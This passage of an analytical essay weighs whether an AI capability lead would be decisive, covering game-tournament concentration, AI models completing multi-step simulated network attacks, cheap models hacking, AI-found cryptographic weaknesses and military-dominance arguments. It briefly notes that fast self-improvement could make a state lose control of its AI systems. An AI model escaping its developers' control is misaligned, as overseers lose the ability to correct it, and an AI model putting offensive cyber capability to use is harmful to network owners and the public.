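Grouping the same match results by developer or country instead of by system can only raise the index, because the square of a sum of shares is larger than the sum of their squares. If one developer made the systems with 50% and 15%, H rises to 0.49 and the effective number falls to 2.0. If the top three systems come from one country and the other two from another, H is 0.82 and the effective number is 1.2.

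Murphy lists games and wins for every model, which is enough to calculate the index for Agent Island. The five models with the most wins won 34% of the games, and the top ten won 58%. To interpret the index fairly, we also need to calculate it for seats (player places in the games), because a developer that enters more models will win more games even if its models are no better than anyone else's.

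| Agent Island, counted by | H of seats | H of wins | Effective contenders by seats | Effective contenders by wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.03 | 0.04 | 32 | 23 |
| Developer | 0.15 | 0.22 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Country | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Wins look extremely concentrated by country, mostly because the seats were concentrated too. American developers filled 70% of the seats and won 77% of the games, while Chinese developers filled 28% and won 22%. OpenAI's result owes more to how its models played, since it had 21% of the seats and won 35% of the games.

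The shares are also distorted because models played different numbers of games. GPT-5.2 played 249 games and GPT-5.5 played 152, so GPT-5.2 has more wins (77) despite its lower skill. At its actual win rate, GPT-5.5 would have won about 111 of 249 games.

The index is harder to interpret when every match has only two players. If ten systems each play the other nine once and the stronger one always wins, the best system wins all nine of its matches, but that is only 20% of the 45 matches played. H is 0.14, equivalent to about seven effective contenders, even though the systems are strictly ranked. Raw win counts would also mislead on the ten-game leaderboard, because the organisers saved money by scheduling many more matches between close rivals than between unequal ones. A dominant model therefore had fewer chances to collect easy wins.

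Counting first places works better there. Carbon is first in six of the ten games (chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Lines of Action, bargaining and word association). Fable 5.2, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lead one each. H is 0.40, equivalent to 2.5 contenders. By developer, Google has seven first places, OpenAI two and Anthropic one, so H is 0.54, equivalent to 1.9 contenders. By country H is 1, but only because all four developers are American, so the tournament can't show whether American systems beat Chinese ones.

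With only ten first places to count, a little luck can change H. Carbon is second in the Coin Game and Dark Hex, and in both its 95% interval overlaps with the leader's. If it had won both, H would be 0.66.

### A clear top and a crowded middle

Carbon clearly leads the ten-game leaderboard. Its 95% interval runs from 416 to 432, while Argon's ends at 368. Argon and Fable 5.2 are five points apart, which is too close to rank them, and Astra is more than 40 points behind them.

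The order in the middle of the list means little. From GPT-6.1 Terra in fourteenth place to GPT-5.2 in twenty-fourth, no model is more than nine points ahead of the next, and a nine-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 51%. Across the whole list, the results show with 95% confidence which model is stronger for only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours, but for 691 of all 741 pairs. It is therefore safe to say that the model in tenth place is stronger than the one in thirtieth, but usually not that a model is stronger than the one just below it.

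To check whether the top of the list depends on how the games are combined, Plomecka and colleagues tried six other methods, such as averaging each model's rank or weighting each category of game equally. The top four stayed the same under five of these, and under the sixth GPT-5.5 narrowly displaced Astra. Leaving out any single game didn't change the top four. This check is useful because Google makes Carbon and Argon, and its staff chose the games and built the harness. The choice of games can favour one developer, even though the rules of a game leave little room for a biased judge.

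In the earlier tournament, wins were concentrated within each game, but the rankings agreed less between games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared models available in February 2026 in chess, poker and Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify hidden enemies through discussion. Gemini 3 Pro was first in chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker, where it folded too many playable hands. GPT-5.2 was first in poker, third in Werewolf and fourth in chess.

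Concentration also varies with the type of game. On the ten-game leaderboard, 1,648 points separate the best and worst models in chess, compared with 317 in bargaining. The worst model would almost never beat the best in chess, but its expected score in bargaining is 14%. Chess results are therefore a poor basis for predicting how one-sided a real contest will be if it resembles a negotiation.

### How entrants and harnesses change the result

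A system's rating depends on the pool of opponents it is rated against. When Plomecka and colleagues expanded their leaderboard from 23 models to 39, GPT-5.5's rating fell from 311 to 284, although neither the model nor its harness had changed. They held the average rating of 15 unchanged models constant, so the drop wasn't due to drift in the scale.

In simulations that removed a model and then entered it again as if it were new, the three top models ended up 61 to 71 points below their real ratings. The scheduler stopped lopsided pairings almost at once, so each model played mostly against closely rated opponents. One combined rating can't capture a system that is strong in some games and weak in others, so its rating depends on the mix of opponents. The drop in the simulations is about as large as Carbon's whole lead over Argon. Carbon's published interval of about eight points either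 way covers only the luck in the matches played, so it makes the rating look more certain than it is.

None of the top three models has played poker on this leaderboard, and Astra leads that game. A full set of results might narrow the gap between Astra and the top three.

In Agent Island the pool can change the result more directly, because the eliminated players choose the winner. Murphy found that, in finals between models from different developers, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer. For OpenAI the effect was 15.7 points, and for Anthropic it was too small to distinguish from chance. The players were anonymous, so jurors may have been responding to a familiar style of argument. Whatever the cause, a developer with many entrants gains jurors who tend to favor its models, as well as extra seats. The Plackett–Luce rule assumes that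 a player's skill doesn't depend on who else is in the game, and Murphy acknowledges that this finding casts doubt on the assumption.

Changing the harness can affect ratings more than changing the pool of opponents. When eight models on the ten-game leaderboard played again under an updated harness, their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, enough to give it an expected score of 64% against the same model under the old harness. Part of the rise may come from the change in opponents, but no model that kept its old harness gained more than 19 points.

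In the earlier chess tournament, the harness didn't list the legal moves, and a model that proposed four illegal moves in a row lost the game. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often needed more than ten retries to finish a game. Their low ratings therefore partly measure how well they kept track of the board, and listing the legal moves would probably have narrowed the gap.

Results also depend on how much a model reasons before it moves. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal ratings when the ten-game leaderboard began, at 247 and 243. In checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, Opus used about two to three times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol and won 54 matches to 13, with one draw. Sol used twice as many as Opus in poker and bargaining, and won poker 118 to 82 and bargaining 8 to 2, with 12 draws. But Sol also won all eight chess games with slightly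 fewer tokens, so the amount of reasoning doesn't explain every result. Still, a difference between two systems in a tournament may partly reflect how much computation each one used.

### Upsets, cycles and small samples

Using a single rating means assuming that results are transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. Actual results aren't always transitive. In poker, GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, losing 95 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a forced bet used as the unit of account). Yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, which finished two places above it.

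Grok 4 finished third in the same tournament by chips won, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It placed that high because it won many chips from weak players, winning 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. Whether Grok 4 was among the systems that win most contests therefore depends on the measure, chips or matches. Chips may be the better measure for a company whose profit depends on the size of its gains, but a government that has to survive every confrontation should look at matches.

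Apparent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are often noise. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found an average of two cycles per random sample of 1,000 of their Werewolf games, but none in the full set of 31,472. An analyst who sees a cycle in a few dozen matches should collect more results before concluding that it is real.

The number of matches needed to tell two models apart depends on how much luck the game involves. In text chess, each pair played 40 games, and Gemini 3 Pro's rating interval still ran from 1217 to 1428. Even if Gemini's true rating were at the bottom of its interval and Grok 4's were at the top of its own, Gemini's expected score against Grok 4 would be 88% instead of 96%, so Gemini would still be much stronger. Poker involves more luck. Each model played about 180,000 hands, and the organisers dealt every set of cards twice with the seats swapped,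 so that both sides played the good hands. Even so, the intervals of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overlap.

### From a game to a conflict

Swapping seats is good practice in a tournament because it removes advantages unrelated to skill. In a conflict, one side may still have more money, better information or the first move. A rating therefore predicts who would win if only the systems differed. Contests in which AI systems attack and defend computer networks are closer to real conflict, but their organisers also have to decide what each side starts with.

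Rules alone can shift the result considerably. While designing their version of Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats, so both teams had the same ability. The villagers won 73% of games under the standard rules, and 57% after changes to the voting order, the handling of ties and whom the doctor could protect. Nobody balances the sides this way in a war or a market, and a weaker system on the favoured side may beat a stronger one.

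A tournament also lets players lose many times without serious consequences. Murphy warns that models received no reward for winning Agent Island and might behave differently if more were at stake. A state that relied on its systems for a decisive strategic advantage would need to win repeatedly. With a 96% chance of winning each contest, as in the chess example, it would have only a 44% chance of winning twenty independent contests in a row.

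The organiser of a tournament chooses the games, whereas in a conflict each side tries to fight where it is strong. GPT-5.2's expected score against Carbon is 19% across all the games combined, but it would be 90% if GPT-5.2 could always pick Dots and Boxes.

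## Testing the question in cyber operations

Hacking offers the best evidence so far that a small lead in AI capability can change who wins. An attack on a company's network takes many steps in sequence, and an attacker who gets halfway often gains little. A system that is slightly better at every step can therefore complete attacks that its rival almost never finishes.

### How small differences add up over a long attack

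If a system completes each step of an attack with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes all n of them with probability pⁿ. Over 32 steps, a system that succeeds 90% of the time at each step finishes 3% of its attacks. At 95% a step it finishes 19%, and at 98% it finishes 52%. The best of these systems would score only eight points higher than the worst on a test of single steps, but it would finish about fifteen times as many attacks.

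The effect of a small lead also depends on the length of the attack. Over five steps, the same systems would finish 59%, 77% and 90% of the time, so even the weakest would be a serious threat. Over 200 steps, the best would finish only 2% of the time. A small lead matters most when an attack is too long for the weaker system but not for the stronger one.

Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, so a system may finish more or fewer of its attacks than the formula predicts. Suppose a system succeeds 99% of the time at 31 of the steps and 20% of the time at the remaining one. Its average is 96.5%, but it finishes only 15% of its attacks, compared with 32% if all the steps were equally hard. Early success can also make later steps easier, for instance when a system starts with a good plan. If a system's success rate at each step is 99% in half of its runs and 91% in the other half,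 it averages 95% a step but finishes 39% of its attacks, twice what the formula gives.

Retries have the largest effect. A system that has an 80% chance of succeeding at each step has less than a 0.1% chance of completing all 32 steps. With a second, independent try at every step, its success rate per step rises to 96% and its chance of finishing rises to 27%. The formula explains why small gains can have large effects, but it is a poor way to predict a particular model's performance in a long attack from its score on short tasks.

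### Results on a 32-step simulated network

AISI tests models on a cyber range called The Last Ones, which imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Released | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
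| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Finished in 3 of 10 runs (a later version in 6 of 10) |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Finished in 3 of 10 runs |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | April 2026 | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 |

In February the best model in this table got halfway through the attack on average, and by the end of April two companies had models that could finish it. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% success rate per step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would then double the number of completed attacks.

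Ten runs are too few to be sure that the later version of Mythos Preview was better. If both versions had the same true success rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as three successes against six about a quarter of the time. The contrast between models that finish and models that stall early is more convincing. AISI found broadly consistent results for the open-weight models on its other ranges. But it treats the ranges as weaker evidence than its much larger set of narrow tasks, on which the open-weight models lagged by four to five months.

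GLM-5.2's results are a reason not to rely on the simple formula. On average, the model kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which suggests that a few hard steps limited its progress more than a steady risk of failure at every step did. AISI can't tell from such a stall whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. The difference matters for how long a lead lasts, because a better harness might fix the second problem without any improvement in the model.

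These ranges are also easier than a well-defended network. AISI notes that they have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, and that the attack starts at the point where the attacker first gets into the network. Active defenders make long attacks harder to finish because the attacker has to avoid being caught at every step. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance at each step of noticing and removing the intruder. The attacker then has a 19% chance of lasting 32 steps, and a system that finishes 60% of its attacks on an undefended range would finish only about 12%. The results are therefore good evidence that some models can carry out a long attack unaided, but much weaker evidence that they would succeed against a bank with a competent security team.

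### Cheap models and repeated attempts

An attacker with a fixed budget can choose between a few runs of a strong model and many runs of a weak one. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run costs about as much as 71 DeepSeek runs.

The value of those 71 runs depends on why the cheap model fails. If each run independently had a 1% chance of finishing, the model would have a 51% chance of finishing at least once. If it gets stuck at the same step every time, more runs won't help. A defended network also limits the number of attempts, because failed ones can alert the defenders.

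Tests by XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, suggest that cheaper models now have that small chance on many tasks. According to CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, XBOW found that models such as GLM-5.2, Grok 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.1 do very well at many hacking tasks. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said that users can afford to give these models more time, and that they then overtake the frontier models. This didn't work half a year earlier, because an open model would get lost on a long, complex task. Ziegler thinks the cheaper models are already the better choice for attackers.

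XBOW has a commercial interest in cheap models that hack well, but its finding is compatible with AISI's. A model can find and exploit a flaw in a website and still fail at a 32-step attack on a whole network. Ziegler describes a threshold, and cheap models seem to have crossed it for website flaws before crossing it for network attacks.

Frontier models also improved in XBOW's tests, with GPT-5 missing 40% of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 missing 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without a program's source code, which outside attackers often lack, than an earlier version did with it. Even the strongest models don't lead at every stage of an attack. Mythos Preview was exceptional at reasoning about source code, but CyberScoop reports that it was less effective at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

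### What the harness contributes

Hacking competitions give another reason to doubt that the model alone decides the result. In a Capture the Flag contest, players solve security puzzles to retrieve hidden strings of text. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) combined published benchmarks with observation of live events and three interviews. In those benchmarks, adding a harness substantially raised results in every category of puzzle.

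Players reported a sudden improvement in January and February 2026. Macaulay and colleagues think it followed the growth of context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) more closely than the release of any one model. Early models could hold 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, often less than a whole puzzle, but by early 2026 some could hold nearly a million. The evidence is partly players' memories, and larger context windows arrived with new models, so the two causes are hard to separate. But if the explanation is right, a follower can close part of a gap in hacking by improving memory and tools, without matching the leader's general ability.

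The gains were large enough to change who could compete. After the organisers of a beginners' contest told Macaulay and colleagues that language models weren't much help, the researchers built an agent that solved twenty of the puzzles in under ten minutes. At Insomni'hack, the winning team solved 27 of 30 puzzles using AI. The other three were an eight-gigabyte file that the organisers had to hand out physically, a video game on a real console, and a puzzle that required players to manipulate the organisers in person.

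How agents work together can matter as much as the tools they have. Anthropic had Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source programs. Agents that worked separately found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. A group that shared information used about four times as many tokens (27 million) and found nearly thirteen times as many vulnerabilities (266).

The token counts don't really support CyberScoop's comment that few people or organisations could pay for research of this kind. At AISI's figure of $85 for 100 million tokens of Claude Opus, 27 million tokens would cost about $23, and most companies could afford even a model several times as expensive. Access to Mythos Preview was probably harder to get than the money.

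### Attack against defence

A lead in hacking is worth less to an attacker if AI helps defenders just as much. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested this by having AI agents attack and defend in 23 contests. The defending agents patched a flaw 54.3% of the time, while the attacking agents got into the other side's system 28.3% of the time. The defenders' higher rate included patches that broke the service. It fell to 23.9% when a patch counted only if the service kept running, and to 15.2% when the defenders also had to keep every intruder out. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

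The study doesn't prove that attack and defence are equal, because with only 23 contests it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either side. It does show that the result depends on what defenders have to achieve, and a hospital that must stay open has to meet the stricter standard. The study compares attacking with defending, so it doesn't show what happens when one side has a much better model.

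Suppose, for illustration, that a website has three flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and that a model's chance of missing each is independent of the others. At XBOW's miss rates, an attacker would find at least one flaw 94% of the time with GPT-5 and 99.9% of the time with GPT-5.5. A defender has to find all three, and would do so 22% of the time with GPT-5 and 73% of the time with GPT-5.5. The better model therefore helps the defender more than the attacker in a search for flaws.

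In a long attack, the attacker has to succeed at every step, so a better model helps the attacker more. Which effect is larger depends on the target. An organisation that can patch quickly gains a lot from having the best model first. One that runs old equipment it can't update gains much less, because finding a flaw doesn't help if nobody can fix it.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

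Macaulay and colleagues wrote that language models reliably fail at advanced lattice-based cryptography and other problems that call for new mathematics. This doesn't describe the best systems at the end of the year, though it may have been true of competition puzzles in the spring.

The first signs came from published research. In July, Anthropic disclosed that it had used Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that the US standards institute NIST then dropped HAWK from consideration. In October, after OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results that it attributed to an internal model, The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported concern among some of the world's leading cryptographers.

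Then two discoveries became public within three days, and many people confused them. The first concerned post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. NIST published standards for it in 2024, and two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers by its unreleased models. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, one describes a quantum algorithm that in theory solves some of these lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses.

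The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), made up of outside cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as roughly n^(O(log n)), where n is the size of each component of the lattice and the number of components stays fixed. This grows more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. But the NIST standards fix n at 256 and become more secure by adding components, so the improvement doesn't make them easier to break. Even against the smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers. CIRG expects somebody to improve the quantum attack soon, but can't yet say whether that will ever threaten the standards in practice.

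The second discovery is more serious, and much less about it is public. On 2 December, the NSA announced that frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use, and called for an immediate move to post-quantum methods. That evening OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare and other companies made the same appeal. Cloudflare's chief executive said his company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’: Tech giants urge encryption overhaul after AI warning*.

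At first it was unclear whether the NSA was referring to Anthropic's lattice papers, but a US official said it was not, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

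In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that each company, working on its own, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods used online while its researchers were testing unreleased models. These flaws come from the mathematics of the methods themselves, so nobody can remove them by correcting a mistake in the code. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

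Nobody has confirmed that an AI system can read encrypted messages. Elon Musk repeated a rumour that AI researchers had cracked RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, but experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA suggested RSA with larger, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch, which it probably would not have done if it believed RSA was broken at every key size.

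The same guidance tells operators of sensitive government networks to remove several other encryption methods, including some common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. That instruction is weak evidence about what the companies found, because none of those methods had been approved for national security systems.

On the same day, the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat and said in a joint statement with two other US agencies that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". These can both be true, because *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that adversaries are already recording encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A message that has to stay secret until 2040 is at risk today if someone stores it now and learns to decrypt it in 2032, but a card payment that matters for only a week is not.

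How credible these claims are depends on whom one trusts. OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from a reputation for powerful models, and outside cryptographers can't check the size of a weakness they haven't seen. Whitehouse's confirmation helps, although his agency learned of the discovery from its American partner rather than making it independently. Readers can reasonably accept that the weaknesses are real. The public doesn't know whether they make an attack ten times easier or a billion times easier, or whether they would ever decide a conflict.

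The most important detail for the question of concentration is that two companies made such discoveries separately. Neither has said whether they found the same weakness, but evidently neither had this kind of ability to itself for long. Their statement adds that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The joint government statement, as summarised in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, predicts that such capabilities will be widely used, including by criminals and adversaries of the United States.

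The time this leaves for replacing old encryption is short. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward their own migration by several years and plan to finish in the first half of 2027. A June 2026 executive order gives government bodies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2031 to change their digital signatures. If a rival reached the same ability seven months after the December announcement, which was roughly the longest recent lag of open models on AISI's tests, it would have it in July 2027. The two companies would have just finished by then, and an agency working to the 2030 deadline would have more than two years to go. (The lag may be quite different for mathematical discoveries, and it would run from the undisclosed date of the discovery.)

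### Which tasks only the top systems can do

By mid-2026, only the best closed models could finish a long attack on a simulated network without human help. Finding new weaknesses in widely used cryptography seems to require systems that even paying customers can't get, although nobody outside the companies can test how a public model would do with enough time and a good harness. Cheaper models can now solve easy and intermediate competition puzzles and do much of the work of finding and exploiting flaws in websites.

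Leading developers have matched each other's cyber capabilities quickly. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, and each finished the cyber range in three of ten runs. Open-weight models have taken longer to catch up. On AISI's tests since 2025, they have taken between four and ten months, and about seven months for long attacks.

Adding seven months to April gives November 2026 as a rough date for an open model that can finish the 32-step attack. In October, Epoch AI's cyber index put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of March or April, which is consistent with that date. But an index score doesn't show that a model can complete a long attack, and April's jump was unusually large, so the usual lag may not apply to it. A security team probably has half a year before attackers can run a model with a new capability on their own machines, where no developer can monitor them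 or cut them off.

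## Judging whether a lead would decide a conflict between states

A state that can break into its rival's networks has an advantage, but the rival may be able to fight on without them. To judge whether an AI lead would settle a conflict between states, an analyst can check four conditions:

1. The capability affects something that settles the conflict, such as the rival's ability to fight, supply its people or retaliate.
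2. The leader can put the capability to use before the rival catches up.
3. The rival can't offset it by retaliating or by some cheaper means.
4. The rival can't defend itself with an AI slightly weaker than the leader's.

All four conditions have to hold. Suppose state A's AI makes it possible to find submarines, and state B keeps nuclear missiles at sea. Finding the submarines wouldn't decide a conflict if B has as many missiles on land. A also needs sensors across whole oceans, and B may have an equally good AI before A finishes installing them. B could release cheap decoys that sound like submarines. B's AI, though half a year behind A's, may also be good enough to plan submarine routes that A's sensors can't track.

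A lead can decide one war without giving its holder a decisive strategic advantage over every rival. The conditions for deciding a war are much harder to meet against a state with nuclear weapons than against one without them.

### The case that a lead could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best humans. If they worked on weapons, they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robot factories would then produce the new weapons in quantities no rival could match.

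Aschenbrenner's historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. By his count, the coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, stealth, sensors and tank sights. Malkasian (2021) gives a lower figure of 240 coalition soldiers killed, or about one in 3,700, compared with between one in 50 and one in 20 in most earlier wars.

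How far the comparison applies to AI depends on how much AI speeds up research. If AI produced a century of progress in a decade, ten times the usual pace, a lead of two to three years would equal the 20 to 30 years that separated the coalition from Iraq. This roughly fits Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive. At the same pace, a lead of six months, about China's lag in late 2026, would equal only five years. For six months to equal 20 years, research would have to run at 40 times the usual pace.

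The coalition had also built its weapons in large numbers before the war began. According to Malkasian, air attacks destroyed a fifth of Iraq's troops, tanks and armoured carriers before the ground war. A state whose AI designs a better aircraft would still have to build hundreds of them.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough to decide a conflict if AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly, because the leader would have substantially superhuman systems while its rival had roughly human-level ones. The leader might not need much new hardware. It could shut down the rival's military by hacking, or use a limited number of drones to threaten the rival's leaders. These methods suit a short lead better than building robot armies would, since software takes little time to copy. But the hacking would have to disable nearly all of the rival's military at once, including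 forces kept off outside networks.

The Gulf War is also a favourable example. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, groups it with Grenada and Panama as a fairly quick American success. It contrasts these with Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States also had overwhelming firepower and important technical advantages but got less decisive results. Even in 1991, the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power after driving Iraq out of Kuwait. The war shows that a state with a technological lead can destroy an army in the open, but that is less than imposing its preferences on another state.

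### Weapons that an AI lead might produce

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. It compares a state that alone possesses superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison is not clear-cut, because the Spanish also had many thousands of local allies and smallpox killed much of the population. The table pairs some of the weapons that the paper considers possible with ways a rival might offset them. The offsets are illustrations, and nobody knows how well they would work.

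| Possible capability | What the rival would lose | How the rival might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden cyberattack on all critical infrastructure | Power, communications, transport | Nuclear retaliation; keeping controls off networks |
| Next-generation drones | Control of the battlefield | Nuclear retaliation; large numbers of cheaper drones |
| "Transparent ocean" that reveals submarines | Retaliation from the sea | Missiles on land; decoys |
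| Ability to find mobile missile launchers | Retaliation from land | Missiles at sea; decoys |
| Missile defence that stops a retaliatory strike | Retaliation by ballistic missile | More warheads; other means of delivery |
| "Fog of war machine" that produces elaborate deceptions | A reliable picture of events | Separate channels that people check; orders given in advance |

Cyberattacks and drones could do enormous damage but would leave the rival's nuclear weapons in place. Finding submarines, finding mobile launchers and intercepting missiles each weaken one part of the rival's ability to retaliate. Against a rival with missiles on land and at sea, the leader would probably need several of these capabilities at about the same time.

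### Disarming a nuclear rival

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it. Better sensors could locate even the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage weapons from within the rival's territory, and interceptors could stop whatever the rival still launched.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a post by Pimpale on a personal blog, says the attacker would have to destroy almost all of the rival's silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines, so that too few remained for a response that could deter the attack. The post expects AI to make such a strike practical.

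"Almost all" is a hard standard to meet because arsenals are large. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has the same independent chance of disabling each one.

| Chance of disabling each warhead | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

An attacker that can destroy each of a rival's 200 warheads with 99% reliability should expect two to survive and has only a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of destroying them all. For a 95% chance, it would need a reliability of about 99.97%. Against two rivals with 200 warheads each, even 99.9% reliability would give only a 67% chance of disarming both.

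Missile defence improves the attacker's odds considerably. If the attacker disables 99% of the rival's warheads on the ground and intercepts 90% of any that are launched, each warhead has a one in 1,000 chance of arriving, and the chance that none arrives is again 82%. Aschenbrenner cites a single attack in which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 Iranian missiles. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through.

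The result also depends on whether warheads survive independently. If the 200 warheads sit on 20 submarines or launchers with ten each, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of the 20, an average of two warheads still survive. The attacker's chance of leaving none rises to 82%, but if it misses one submarine or launcher, it faces ten warheads. A common cause of failure could be worse for the attacker, because one wrong assumption, for example about the rival's launch codes, could make the whole attack fail.

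The decision to attack also depends on what losses the attacker would accept. At 99% reliability, there is a 68% chance that no more than two warheads survive, so a leader willing to lose two cities might attack. Very few conflicts would justify that loss to the attacker. Most leaders would also doubt the 99% figure, because they can't rehearse a surprise attack on the rival's actual arsenal. A leader who thinks the true reliability is equally likely to be 99.9% or 90% would put the chance of complete success at only 41%.

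Advocates of the dominance view can reply that a superintelligence would design better weapons and estimate their reliability more accurately than any human staff. That may be true, but the rival can respond by moving its warheads, building more of them or preparing to launch as soon as it detects an attack. The calculation shows that a system that nearly always works isn't enough, and that the leader also needs to be confident that a disarming strike will succeed, though it doesn't prove that such a strike is impossible.

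### Whether one step ahead is enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether being first would be decisive even if very advanced AI is extremely powerful. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.) They picture progress as a series of capability levels. A state at level 30 might have a decisive strategic advantage over a rival at level 15, even if no level gives a decisive advantage over the one just below it. The leader would then have to get far ahead, which rivals can prevent by copying its methods, stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres.

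The argument works best for conflicts as a whole. In a particular contest, one step in capability can matter a lot. For example, only the strongest models could finish some long cyberattacks. But a war includes many contests, and the leader's newest system is unlikely to cross the decisive threshold in all of them at once. A defender may also need less capability than an attacker. For example, if last year's model can recognise an incoming drone, the attacker gains little from flying it with this year's model.

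The usual reply is that AI could improve itself so quickly that the leader passes through many levels of capability before anyone can react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that this would make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no state would have the advantage. That is a good reason for a state not to want such rapid self-improvement, but it doesn't reassure the rival much, since the leader might keep control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call their considerations inconclusive.

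### Cheap systems and the war in Ukraine

A weaker state may be able to offset a rival's frontier AI system without having one of its own. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticise the belief that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on the computing power used to train it. Their main example is Ukraine, whose army uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These models run on Nvidia Jetson Orin chips, which are roughly 14 times less powerful than the company's H200 data-centre chip. Small vision models like these can help a drone recognise and follow a target when jamming cuts the link to its pilot.

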